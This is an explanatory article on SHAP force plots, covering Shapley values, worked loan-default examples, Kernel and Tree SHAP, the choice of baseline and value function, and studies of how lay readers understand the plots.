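# SHAP force plots: how they explain a single prediction and how lay readers understand them

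## What it means to explain one prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns a number to each of the model's inputs, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. A force plot shows those numbers as segments of one horizontal bar. Red segments show inputs that raised the prediction, blue segments show inputs that lowered it, and the two colours meet at the value the model predicted. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on a rule for sharing winnings among players that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

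A predictive model takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. For example, a lender might have records of several thousand past borrowers, showing their income, age, existing debt, number of missed payments, and whether they repaid the loan. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns associated with default and produces a model. The model takes the first four facts about a new applicant and returns a risk of default, say 28%. Each of the four facts is a feature, and the 28% is the prediction. The model supplies only this number, and the lender makes the decision, such as whether to refuse the loan, ask for a guarantor, or charge more interest.

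### One case or the whole model

Someone who asks for an explanation of the lender's model may want to know how it treats applicants in general, or why it gave one applicant 28%. These questions can have different answers even when the model is very simple. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) gives the example of a model that doubles its first feature, subtracts three times its second and adds 4. Both features range evenly from −1 to 1, and the average prediction is 4. Across all cases, the second feature matters more. But when the first feature is 1/2 and the second is 1/3, the first adds 1 to the average and the second subtracts 1, so the two features matter equally and the prediction is 4.

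Few models in use are that simple. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained a model that estimates the chance that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It combines 2,000 decision trees, each a branching set of questions about the person. That is too many trees for anyone to keep in mind or to replace with a short list of coefficients. Lundberg and Lee argued that relationships which are hard to summarize briefly across all cases are easier to describe for one case at a time.

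An explanation of one prediction applies only to that case. Suppose one applicant in a hundred has a past bankruptcy, and the lender's model includes this as a feature. Averaged over all applicants, bankruptcy will contribute little to the predictions, but it may account for most of the prediction for an applicant who has one.

### Why this prediction and not the average

A feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much of one prediction the method credits to it. In an invented example, the lender's model outputs an average of 12% across past applicants and 28% for this applicant. An attribution might credit missed payments with +11 percentage points, existing debts with +9, income with −4 and age with 0. These sum to +16, the difference between 12% and 28%.

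These numbers are all measured against the base value of 12, which is the average output over a chosen set of cases. "+11 for missed payments" means "+11 compared with not knowing about the missed payments". If the lender averaged over approved applicants only and got 6%, the attributions would have to add up to 22 points and would probably change size. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) treat Shapley-based attributions as contrasts between one case and a set of reference cases, and they tie this to older work in cognitive psychology on how people explain things to each other.

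According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research, people explain why an event happened rather than some alternative, even when nobody mentions the alternative. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open it, and a good answer to one of these can be useless for another. Miller calls the unrealised alternative the foil. Philosophers dispute whether every causal explanation has this form, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben as a doubter. The dispute makes little difference for feature attributions, because their definition includes a subtraction, which is already a comparison.

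It matters whose foil is used in the subtraction. A refused applicant presumably wants to know why she was refused rather than accepted. If the lender refuses everyone above 20%, her question is about the gap between 28% and 20%, but the attribution accounts for the gap between 28% and 12%. Much of the answer may carry over, since the same missed payments probably matter for both gaps, but an applicant who takes the attribution as a direct answer to her question slightly misreads it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) go much further in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, arguing that Shapley values are not a natural solution to what people want from an explanation.

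### From Shapley's rule to SHAP

Shapley's original problem, which did not involve prediction, was how to fairly split what several players win by cooperating when some of them matter more than others. Some years later, Shapley (1967) explained his rule for this plainly in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. He imagined the players arriving one at a time in random order, each adding some worth to the group already present. A player's share is the average of that added worth over all possible orders of arrival.

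One of Shapley's examples is a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 60 if one works, 90 if both work, and nothing without the landlord's field. The landlord's share is the average of what he adds when he arrives first (0), second (60) and last (90), which is 50. The peasants are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 40 equally. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable players get equal shares.

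Statisticians were the first to treat features as players, and they did so for whole models. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed using the rule to give each feature in a regression a share of the variation the model explained. These shares describe the regression as a whole and don't explain the result for any particular person in the data.

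Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) extended Shapley's rule to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. In their version, the players are one case's feature values, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for that case and the prediction expected when no feature is known. They turned to game theory because earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and measured how far the prediction moved, which gives misleading results when either of two features is enough to produce the same prediction. Their example is the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one part is 1. Hiding either part alone leaves the answer certainly true, so these methods give neither part any importance, although together they settle the answer. Shapley's rule also includes the case where both parts are hidden. With nothing known, the chance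 of "true" is 3/4. Learning either part first raises it by 1/4, and learning the other then adds nothing, so each part gets an average of 1/8. The two shares add up to the difference between 3/4 and 1.

Their other opening example, about a passenger on the Titanic, looks much more like what SHAP users see today. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and a simple probabilistic model called Naive Bayes put this passenger's chance at 67%. Being female pushed the estimate up, travelling third class pushed it down, and being an adult pushed it down a little. This explanation came from a technique that works only for Naive Bayes, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko's general method gave a very similar one for the same prediction. Because the general method works on any model, they could also compare this explanation with one for a neural network, which had predicted a lower chance for the same woman. Third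 class counted against her much more heavily in the neural network.

Seven years later, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods, some with no apparent link to game theory, all produce a starting value plus one number per feature. They proved that among methods of this form, only Shapley's rule meets three conditions they considered desirable, one being that the numbers add up exactly to the prediction. They named these numbers SHAP values and provided faster ways to estimate them. The force plot is slightly older than the name. It appears in their 2016 paper as a simple picture based on an analogy with physical force.

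### The readers, and three kinds of success

A lay reader of a force plot is someone without training in machine learning. Some lay readers, such as loan applicants and patients, are the subject of the prediction. They may see only one plot in their lives, but they know their own case better than anyone, including facts that no feature records, such as that the missed payments date from three months in hospital. Others, such as loan officers and clinicians, see plots about other people, possibly many a day, and have to act on them. They know lending or medicine well enough to notice when a contribution looks odd, but their training doesn't cover what a base value is. A finding about one group may not apply to the other.

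As early as 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko noted that doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even where the models performed better, and proposed explaining the predictions to overcome this reluctance. One of their examples explained a prediction that a patient's breast cancer would probably not return, attributing it mostly to how few of her lymph nodes had tested positive. They reported that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful. The oncologists' opinion is encouraging, but a reader can find an explanation useful and still misread it. There are at least three separate things a reader might do well or badly.

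One kind of understanding is the ability to read the plot. The applicant has it if she can report that missed payments raised her risk the most, that her income lowered it, and that the total starts from 12%, not zero. The plot shows all the correct answers, so a researcher can mark her replies right or wrong.

Understanding the model is harder, because the reader must work out answers that are no longer on the page. A reader who understands the lender's model has some idea what it would output for a different applicant, or for the same one with half the debt. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested this in 2013 with 122 computer science students. Each student studied seven cases and their outcomes, then had eight minutes with pencil and paper to predict the outcomes of four new ones. One task was to predict how often crickets chirp, which in the data depended on temperature but not on humidity or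 the cricket's length. The students did a first round without explanations and a second with each feature's contribution printed under its value. Every group's errors were lower in the second round. Practice may have helped, since the explanations always came second, although 66 of the students had a different task in the second round and improved too. The contributions for humidity and length were also zero in every row, which made it easier to see what to ignore than it would be with most real models. Computer science students, even first-years, may not be representative of loan applicants.

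In their own 2017 user studies, Lundberg and Lee gave people recruited online a short story and asked them to divide the credit for the outcome. In one story, three men earn $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while another answered four and the last none. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. Across this story, with 52 participants, and one about a sickness score, with 30, people's divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. So the rule seems to match how people share out credit in very small examples. The studies didn't test whether people could understand a chart of someone else's division, and neither they nor the study with the students showed anyone a force plot.

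The remaining kind of success is deciding well. For the loan officer, this means following the model's prediction when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. For the applicant, it may mean contesting the refusal or paying off the debt that would change the result. Reading the plot correctly does not guarantee any of this. An officer can read every segment correctly, have a fair idea of how the model works, and still accept a bad prediction because the plot made it look well reasoned. Another officer might barely glance at the plot and correctly overrule the model because she has phoned the applicant and heard about the hospital. The founding papers tend to describe this goal as trust. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that an explanation makes a prediction easier to understand and to trust, but more trust helps the officer only when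 the model is right.

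## Computing the contributions of each feature

Suppose a lender uses a small model with three yes-or-no features: a missed payment (M), short employment (E) and savings (S). One applicant has all three, and the model puts her risk of default at 36%. The lender cannot compute SHAP values from that prediction alone. It also needs the model's average prediction for every selection of these facts that someone might know about her, including none of them. In this invented case the averages are:

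| Known features | Average predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| none | 20% |
| M | 38% |
| E | 26% |
| S | 14% |
| M and E | 50% |
| M and S | 26% |
| E and S | 18% |
| M, E and S | 36% |

The value function is the rule that produces the averages for an applicant when only some of their features are known. There is more than one such rule, and the calculation below uses the averages in the table without deriving them.

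### Why one order is not enough

The average is 20% when the lender knows nothing about the applicant and 36% when it knows everything, so 16 percentage points must be divided among the three features. One way to divide them is to reveal the facts one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. If the missed payment comes first, the estimate rises from 20% to 38%, and M gets +18. Short employment then raises it to 50% (+12), and savings lower it to 36% (−14). The three contributions add up to 16.

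In the reverse order, savings take the estimate from 20% to 14% (−6), short employment takes it to 18% (+4), and the missed payment takes it to 36% (+18). These also add up to 16, but savings now get −6 instead of −14, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. In this model savings lower the risk more for an applicant who otherwise looks risky, so they get more credit when they come last. All six possible orders give:

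| Order of joining | M | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, E, S | +18 | +12 | −14 |
| M, S, E | +18 | +10 | −12 |
| E, M, S | +24 | +6 | −14 |
| E, S, M | +18 | +6 | −8 |
| S, M, E | +12 | +10 | −6 |
| S, E, M | +18 | +4 | −6 |
| **Average** | **+18** | **+8** | **−10** |

The model receives all three facts at once, so there is no reason to prefer one order over another, and Shapley's rule weights them equally. The SHAP values are the averages in the bottom row, and 20 + 18 + 8 − 10 = 36. According to Lundberg and Lee, the order matters when the model is non-linear or the features depend on one another, which is true of most models complicated enough to need explaining.

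### The formula and its weights

Listing every order involves repetition. In both orders that begin with M, the missed payment takes the estimate from 20% to 38%, and it makes no difference which of the other two features comes next. All that matters for a feature's credit is which features have joined before it. The usual formula therefore adds up over groups of features instead of orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|K|!\,(d-|K|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(K\cup\{i\})-v(K)\bigr]$$

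φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, N is the set of all d features, and K runs through every group of features without i, including the empty group. The value function v(K) is the average prediction when only the features in K are known, which is one row of the first table. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature i joins group K.

The fraction in front is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain it as the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of K come before i. There are |K|! ways to arrange the features before i and (d − |K| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders altogether. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.) With three features, a given feature comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third.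 In the remaining third it comes second, half of the time after each of the others. The missed payment therefore gets

⅓ × 18 + ⅙ × 24 + ⅙ × 12 + ⅓ × 18 = 6 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 18.

The same values come out of a different calculation, which makes it easier to see where the points come from. On their own, the missed payment adds 18 points, short employment adds 6, and savings take off 6. If the effects simply added up, M and E together would give 44%, but the table has 50%, so 6 extra points appear only when both are known. In the same way, M and S together have a joint effect of −6, and E and S have one of −2. Nothing is left over for all three together. Shapley's rule splits each joint effect equally between the two features involved:

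- M gets 18 + 3 − 3 = 18.
- E gets 6 + 3 − 1 = 8.
- S gets −6 − 3 − 1 = −10.

So the +8 for short employment depends partly on the missed payment and the savings. Someone who sees only the three SHAP values cannot tell how much of each comes from a joint effect.

### Three conditions and one solution

Local accuracy, one of the three conditions that Lundberg and Lee set, means that the starting value and the contributions must add up to the prediction, as they do in the loan example.

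Missingness requires that a feature absent from the case get a contribution of zero. It matters little for a loan application with every field filled in, and more for a text, where a given word may not occur. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee reviewed already met this condition, so it is not a reason to prefer Shapley's rule to them.

Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever other features are known, that feature's contribution must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed how a method can break this condition in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Their first model gives a risk score of 80 to people who have both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20. Their second model makes cough matter more by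 adding 10 points for anyone who has one, so someone with both symptoms scores 90 and the average is 25.

An earlier method, by Ando Saabas, follows a person's path down the decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its question. In the first tree, the question about fever comes first, and a person with both symptoms gets 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. In the second tree, cough has a larger effect but gets only 25 points, because its question now comes first and the method uses only one order. SHAP averages both orders, giving 30 points to each symptom in the first tree, and 30 to fever and 35 to cough in the second. The software library for SHAP still offers Saabas's method as a fast approximation, although according to its documentation the method puts too much weight on the lower questions in a tree.

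Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions by adapting a proof that Peyton Young published in 1985. Sarpong and Commey outline an argument that starts from Shapley's own, slightly different conditions and works much like the second calculation above. Any table of averages can be split in exactly one way into effects that each need a particular group of features. Features outside the group must get none of that effect, and those inside it are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares. Adding up a feature's shares of all the effects therefore gives the only contribution it can have under these conditions.

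The theorem assumes that the value function is already fixed. Lundberg and Lee write that the solution is unique "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given rule for turning "these features are known and those are not" into something the model can process. The theorem doesn't determine which rule to use. A lender with a different but reasonable rule would fill in the six middle rows of the table differently, and the theorem would then single out different SHAP values.

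### Linear models

For a linear model, nobody needs to average over orders. Such a model multiplies each feature x by a fixed weight w and adds a constant b. If the features are independent, each one changes the prediction by the same amount whenever it joins, and its SHAP value is

w(x − E[x]),

where E[x] is the feature's average over the background data. Suppose a model computes the risk of default, in percentage points, as 20, plus 5 for each missed payment, minus 2 for each year in the job. The average applicant has missed one payment and has spent five years in her job, so the average prediction is 20 + 5 − 10 = 15. An applicant with three missed payments and one year in her job gets 20 + 15 − 2 = 33. Her missed payments contribute 5 × (3 − 1) = +10. Her one year in the job contributes −2 × (1 − 5) = +8, which is positive even though years in a job lower the risk, because she has fewer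 of them than average.

These contributions add up to 18, so the base value must be 15 for the total to reach the prediction of 33. In general, the base value is b plus the sum of w·E[x] over all features. The 2017 paper gives it as b alone, which is 20 in this example and would make the total 38. That formula is right only when the w·E[x] terms sum to zero, for instance when every feature has an average of zero. It also conflicts with the paper's definition of the base value as the expected output when no features are known, so it looks like a mistake. Anyone who programs the formula as printed will get the right contributions but the wrong base value.

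### Too many groups to count

The loan example needed eight averages because each of the three features is either known or unknown. With d features the number is 2ᵈ, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. Each average may also take many runs of the model, one for each case in the background data. With 100 background cases and twenty features, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast for every possible model as the number of features grows.

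The simplest way to avoid going through every order is to draw some at random and average over those. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders drawn. In the loan example, the contribution of savings ranges from −14 to −6 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of −10 by about a third of a point, and halving that error would take 400 orders.

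Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the contributions together by regression. It treats each group of known features as a data point. The inputs are ones and zeros that mark which features are known, and the outcome is the average prediction for that group. The method then looks for one number per feature such that the base value plus the numbers of the known features comes as close as possible to these outcomes. It must match the prediction exactly when no feature is known and when all are. Every other group K counts with the weight

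$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|K|}\,|K|\,(d-|K|)}$$

in which the large bracket stands for the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups count most. With ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all the groups gives exactly the Shapley values.

The loan example is easy to check by hand because, with three features, all six middle groups have the same weight. Adding the SHAP values to the base value matches the table exactly for M alone (38%) and for E and S together (18%). It gives 28% for E alone and for M and S together, where the table has 26%. The largest errors are 4 points, for S alone (10% instead of 14%) and for M and E together (46% instead of 50%). The squared errors add up to 40. Moving one point from the missed payment to short employment would raise that total to 44,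 and every other division of the 16 points also fits worse than the SHAP values.

For a larger model, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a random sample of groups. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model to reach a given accuracy than sampling for each feature separately. But the result is an estimate, and a second run on the same applicant can give slightly different contributions. The error comes from joint effects between features. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that when the features' effects add up, the sampled estimate is exact as soon as the sample contains enough different groups.

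Pairing each group in the sample with its opposite, the group of all the features it leaves out, reduces the error with little extra computation. The same method works for orders. In the loan example, averaging the results from the order M, E, S and its reverse gives the exact values of +18, +8 and −10, as does averaging any other order with its reverse. The result is exact here because no effect needs all three features. Larger models usually have effects that need three or more features, and pairing then reduces the error without removing it.

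In Chen and colleagues' tests, Kernel SHAP with pairing approached the true values fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a third dataset, with 280 features, the best methods took more samples for the features whose effects vary most. Practitioners used pairing for years without a good explanation of why it helped so much. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) gave one in *PolySHAP*, proving that Kernel SHAP with pairing gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Their own method also adds terms for larger groups, which made the estimates even more accurate.

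Users can also estimate the remaining error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) describes how to calculate a standard deviation for each estimate by recomputing the estimate from resampled groups. The standard deviation reaches zero once the sample includes every group.

### The tree algorithm

For models made of decision trees, such as the 2,000-tree income model, an algorithm called Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, computes the contributions exactly, without sampling groups. In a decision tree, a fully known case follows one branch at each question. If the feature a question asks about is unknown, the calculation can send part of the case down each branch, for instance 30% to the left and 70% to the right if the training cases divided that way. Repeating this for every group of known features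 would take as long as before, so Tree SHAP goes through the tree once for all groups together. At each branch it tracks the proportion of groups that would reach that point, with a separate tally for each group size because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size.

The computation for trees is fast because only the questions on the way to a leaf (an endpoint of the tree) affect whether a case arrives there. Even if a model has 100 features, no leaf in a tree ten questions deep depends on more than ten of them. In a model made of many trees, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the individual trees. The computing time grows with the number of trees, times the number of leaves per tree, times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features,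 in 0.08 seconds.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) added a version that compares the case with one background case at a time and averages the results. Its experiments used 200 background cases. Each version is exact for its own value function, but the two can give different SHAP values for the same prediction when features are correlated.

### Checking the sum

The base value and the SHAP values must add up to the prediction, so anyone who has all three can check them by adding. The SHAP library does this by default for tree models. If the sum doesn't match the prediction, the user may have paired one applicant's contributions with another's prediction, for example. The two numbers may also be in different units. With its default settings, the library explains some common classifiers in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. The correct sum for the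 applicant with a 36% risk would then be −0.58.

Sampled contributions can add up to the right total even when some of them are wrong. If a program samples only two orders in the loan example, M, E, S and E, M, S, it will report +21 for the missed payment, +9 for short employment and −14 for savings. The contribution of savings is off by 4 points, but the three still add up to 16 because the changes along every order add up to 16. Kernel SHAP constrains its regression to give the correct sum, and Chen and colleagues describe a standard correction for other sampling methods that spreads any gap evenly over the features. The correction brings the estimates closer to the true values overall, but it also makes the sum correct however few samples were used. To find sampling error, a user has to repeat the calculation or estimate the standard deviation of its results.

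### Do people share credit the same way?

In their 2017 user studies, Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of people who understand the model, so they used models simple enough to describe in a few lines. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the sickness score example, the score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding cough then lowers it to 2, so fever gets +5 and cough gets −3. Adding cough first swaps these values. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom gets (5 − 3)/2 = +1, even though curing just one of them would raise the score from 2 to 5.

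The same averaging produces the shares in the story of the three men. The man with five correct answers adds 5 dollars if he comes before the man with four and 1 dollar if he comes after him, so his average is 3 dollars. The man with four adds 4 dollars if he comes before the man with five and nothing if he comes after him, so his average is 2 dollars.

In each test, the most common answer agreed better with SHAP than with the rival methods LIME and DeepLIFT, but it may not have been the majority's answer. The sickness score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant could get +1 for each of the two symptoms by splitting the 2 points equally, without considering any orderings of the symptoms. The winnings are a better test because an equal split gives the wrong answer there.

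Two later tests on Mechanical Turk have the same weakness. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the first of their two fever-and-cough models and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was 30 points each, as in SHAP. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports a test in which 33 people each explained twelve cases, and their consensus matched Shapley-based methods in all twelve. But in all four models behind those cases, fever and cough play the same role, and headache, the third symptom, plays none. Anyone who gave nothing to headache or to absent symptoms, and split the change in risk equally among the others, would have matched SHAP every time.

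Participants in the later tests didn't have to read a plot either. They knew the whole model and worked out the contributions themselves, whereas a loan applicant with a force plot sees contributions that have already been computed, from a model she knows almost nothing about.

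## Choosing the baseline and the meaning of an unknown feature

To fill in a table of average predictions like the one in the loan example, the lender has to decide which people to average over and what values to use for the facts it treats as unknown. Different decisions give different SHAP values for the same applicant and model, though every set still adds up to the prediction.

### The average of whom

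Consider a model that uses only income. It starts from a risk of 40% and takes off 0.5 percentage points for every 1,000 of yearly income, so an applicant who earns 40,000 gets 20%. Suppose the lender approved 60% of past applicants, who earned 60,000 on average, and rejected the rest, who earned 35,000. The average over everyone is then 50,000. The formula for linear models gives:

| Background data | Average income | Base value | Contribution of income | Prediction |
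|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50,000 | 15% | +5 | 20% |
| Approved applicants | 60,000 | 10% | +10 | 20% |
| Rejected applicants | 35,000 | 22.5% | −2.5 | 20% |

The first row shows why her predicted risk is higher than that of applicants in general. The second shows what separates her from the people who got a loan. The third compares her with the others the lender turned down, and relative to them her income lowers her predicted risk. A force plot would show the same income in red for the first two backgrounds and in blue for the third. If she saw only the third plot, she might conclude that her income was no obstacle, although it is well below the average for applicants.

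None of these base values is the lender's limit. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) stresses the need to set a reference value for the model's output when a decision depends on a particular value. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 18%, a person earning 44,000 is at the limit, and the applicant's income adds 2 points compared with that person's. Choosing a baseline is harder with several features, because many different applicants have a risk of exactly 18% and somebody has to choose one of them.

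A baseline can also exclude features that an applicant cannot change. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a refused applicant could get a high school diploma but cannot become younger. If the lender compares her with an invented applicant of her own age, age contributes nothing, and SHAP attributes the whole difference between their predictions to features she might change. But someone has to design this invented applicant, and the reader has to remember the design when interpreting the numbers.

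Some programmers use a baseline with zero in every field. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) tries this on a model that adds up its four inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, to get 10. With a baseline of zeros, the contributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 random cases as the baseline, each with inputs between 0 and 10, the base value is 20.36 and the contributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets are correct, but the first looks more natural because zero means "nothing" in this model. Zero doesn't mean that for every feature. No person has a height of zero, and for a yes-or-no feature the meaning of zero depends on which answer the programmer coded as 0. Chen and colleagues showed in their 2022 review that a baseline of average values gives the same contribution for gender whichever way the programmer codes it.

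### Three rules for filling the gaps

Most models can't run with an empty field, so a program that treats a feature as unknown has to substitute a value. In the formulas below, f is the model, x holds the applicant's values, K is the group of known features and K̄ is the group of remaining features.

The single-reference value function takes the missing values from one comparison case r:

$$v(K)=f(x_K,\,r_{\bar K})$$

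The interventional value function, also called marginal, does this for each of n background cases z and averages the predictions:

$$v(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_K,\,z^{(j)}_{\bar K}\bigr)$$

If only income is known, the program takes each background case in turn, replaces its income with the applicant's 40,000, leaves the other fields alone and runs the model.

The conditional value function averages the predictions for people who share the applicant's known values:

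$$v(K)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_K=x_K\bigr]$$

Here X is a person drawn at random from the population. If people who earn 40,000 tend to be young, the conditional average is mostly over young people. The interventional average combines her income with the ages of all the background cases, including those of people who earn three times as much. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two averages are equal only when the features are independent.

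The average prediction for a group can differ from the prediction for its average member. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% to people with no missed payments and 30% to everyone else. If half the background cases have none and half have two, the average prediction is 20%, but the "average applicant" has one missed payment and a risk of 30%. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional SHAP values are the average of the values found by comparing with each background case separately. A single comparison with the average case gives the same result only for linear models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for the average output as a starting point because any single comparison case can be arbitrary.

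The base value also depends on whether the program copies whole background cases or draws each missing value separately. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, half the population has both of two yes-or-no features and half has neither, and the model outputs 1 for people with both and 0 for everyone else. The base value is 0.5 with whole cases but 0.25 with separate draws, because separate draws produce people with only one of the features, who don't exist in the population.

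Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule in 2017. Because that rule is hard to compute, they proposed assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional rule. Kernel SHAP uses the interventional rule, so its values differ from those given by the original definition whenever the features are correlated.

The uniqueness theorem can't be used to choose between these rules, and Sundararajan and Najmi found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's version of it. Adding features in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in the prediction also meets Lundberg and Lee's three conditions, but it usually gives different numbers from Shapley values. The theorem holds only with a further condition, which Shapley included, that interchangeable features get equal shares.

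### A feature and its copy

The difference between the rules is greatest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the lender stores each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax record, and the two always match. The model uses only the income from the form. For one applicant, that income raises the predicted risk to 30%, from an average of 20%.

| Known features | Interventional average | Conditional average |
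|---|---|---|
| neither | 20% | 20% |
| form | 30% | 30% |
| tax record | 20% | 30% |
| both | 30% | 30% |
| **SHAP value of form** | **+10** | **+5** |
| **SHAP value of tax record** | **0** | **+5** |

Under the interventional rule, the tax record never changes the prediction, because the model does not use it. Under the conditional rule, anyone who knows the tax record also knows what is on the form, so whichever of the two comes first gets all 10 points. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 5 points.

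If the lender replaces this model with one that gives each of the two incomes half the weight, every real applicant gets the same prediction as before. The conditional values remain 5 and 5, but the interventional values change from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5. So interventional SHAP can give different explanations for two models that make the same prediction for every real applicant, and conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a field that the model ignores.

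### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Income and age may influence each other in ways nobody fully understands, but the program's output depends only on its inputs. To find out what one input does, an analyst should therefore set it to the applicant's value and leave the others distributed as they were, as the interventional average does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is correct and their definition is not, so bringing the approximation closer to the definition makes the explanation worse.

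Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional SHAP can falsely suggest that a lender broke the law. It may give a large contribution to a feature that the lender is forbidden to use, even if the model does not use it. They saw the same effect in data from 442 diabetes patients, where a linear model ignored seven of the ten features but conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero contributions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, present the same behaviour as potentially useful. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional contribution was zero, but its conditional contribution was not, because it is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could use the conditional contribution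 to check whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic that its builders removed, although, as they concede, an ordinary correlation analysis would also find the correlated inputs. Neither reading is wrong, but an applicant who sees only a red segment labelled with a forbidden feature cannot tell whether the model uses that feature directly or only uses inputs correlated with it.

The main objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on people who could not exist. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who is 35. The data include both her age and her life stage, which follows from age. When Kernel SHAP treats life stage as unknown, it may copy the value from a 63-year-old and run the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Life stage then gets the largest contribution, +0.23. When the calculation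 excludes impossible combinations, life stage gets zero and age gets the largest contribution. Both calculations were exact, so sampling error did not cause the difference.

Lee and colleagues are only partly right to call the first result an artefact. Under the interventional rule, a feature that the model ignores always gets zero, so a contribution of +0.23 proves that this model does use the life stage field. The corrected explanation hides this. But the size of the contribution does depend partly on how the model treats people who could not exist, which nothing in its training data constrained. A dishonest lender could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates against real people but does not discriminate on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination.

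The conditional rule avoids impossible combinations of features, but the lender has to know how the features depend on one another. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried several ways to estimate this. Two assume that the features, or a transformed version of them, follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. Another gives more weight to past cases that resemble the applicant on the known features. It worked less well when many features were known, because few past cases match on many features at once, so the researchers also combined it with the bell-shaped versions. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the true conditional values, so their result shows that Kernel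 SHAP estimates those values poorly, but not that conditional values explain a model better.

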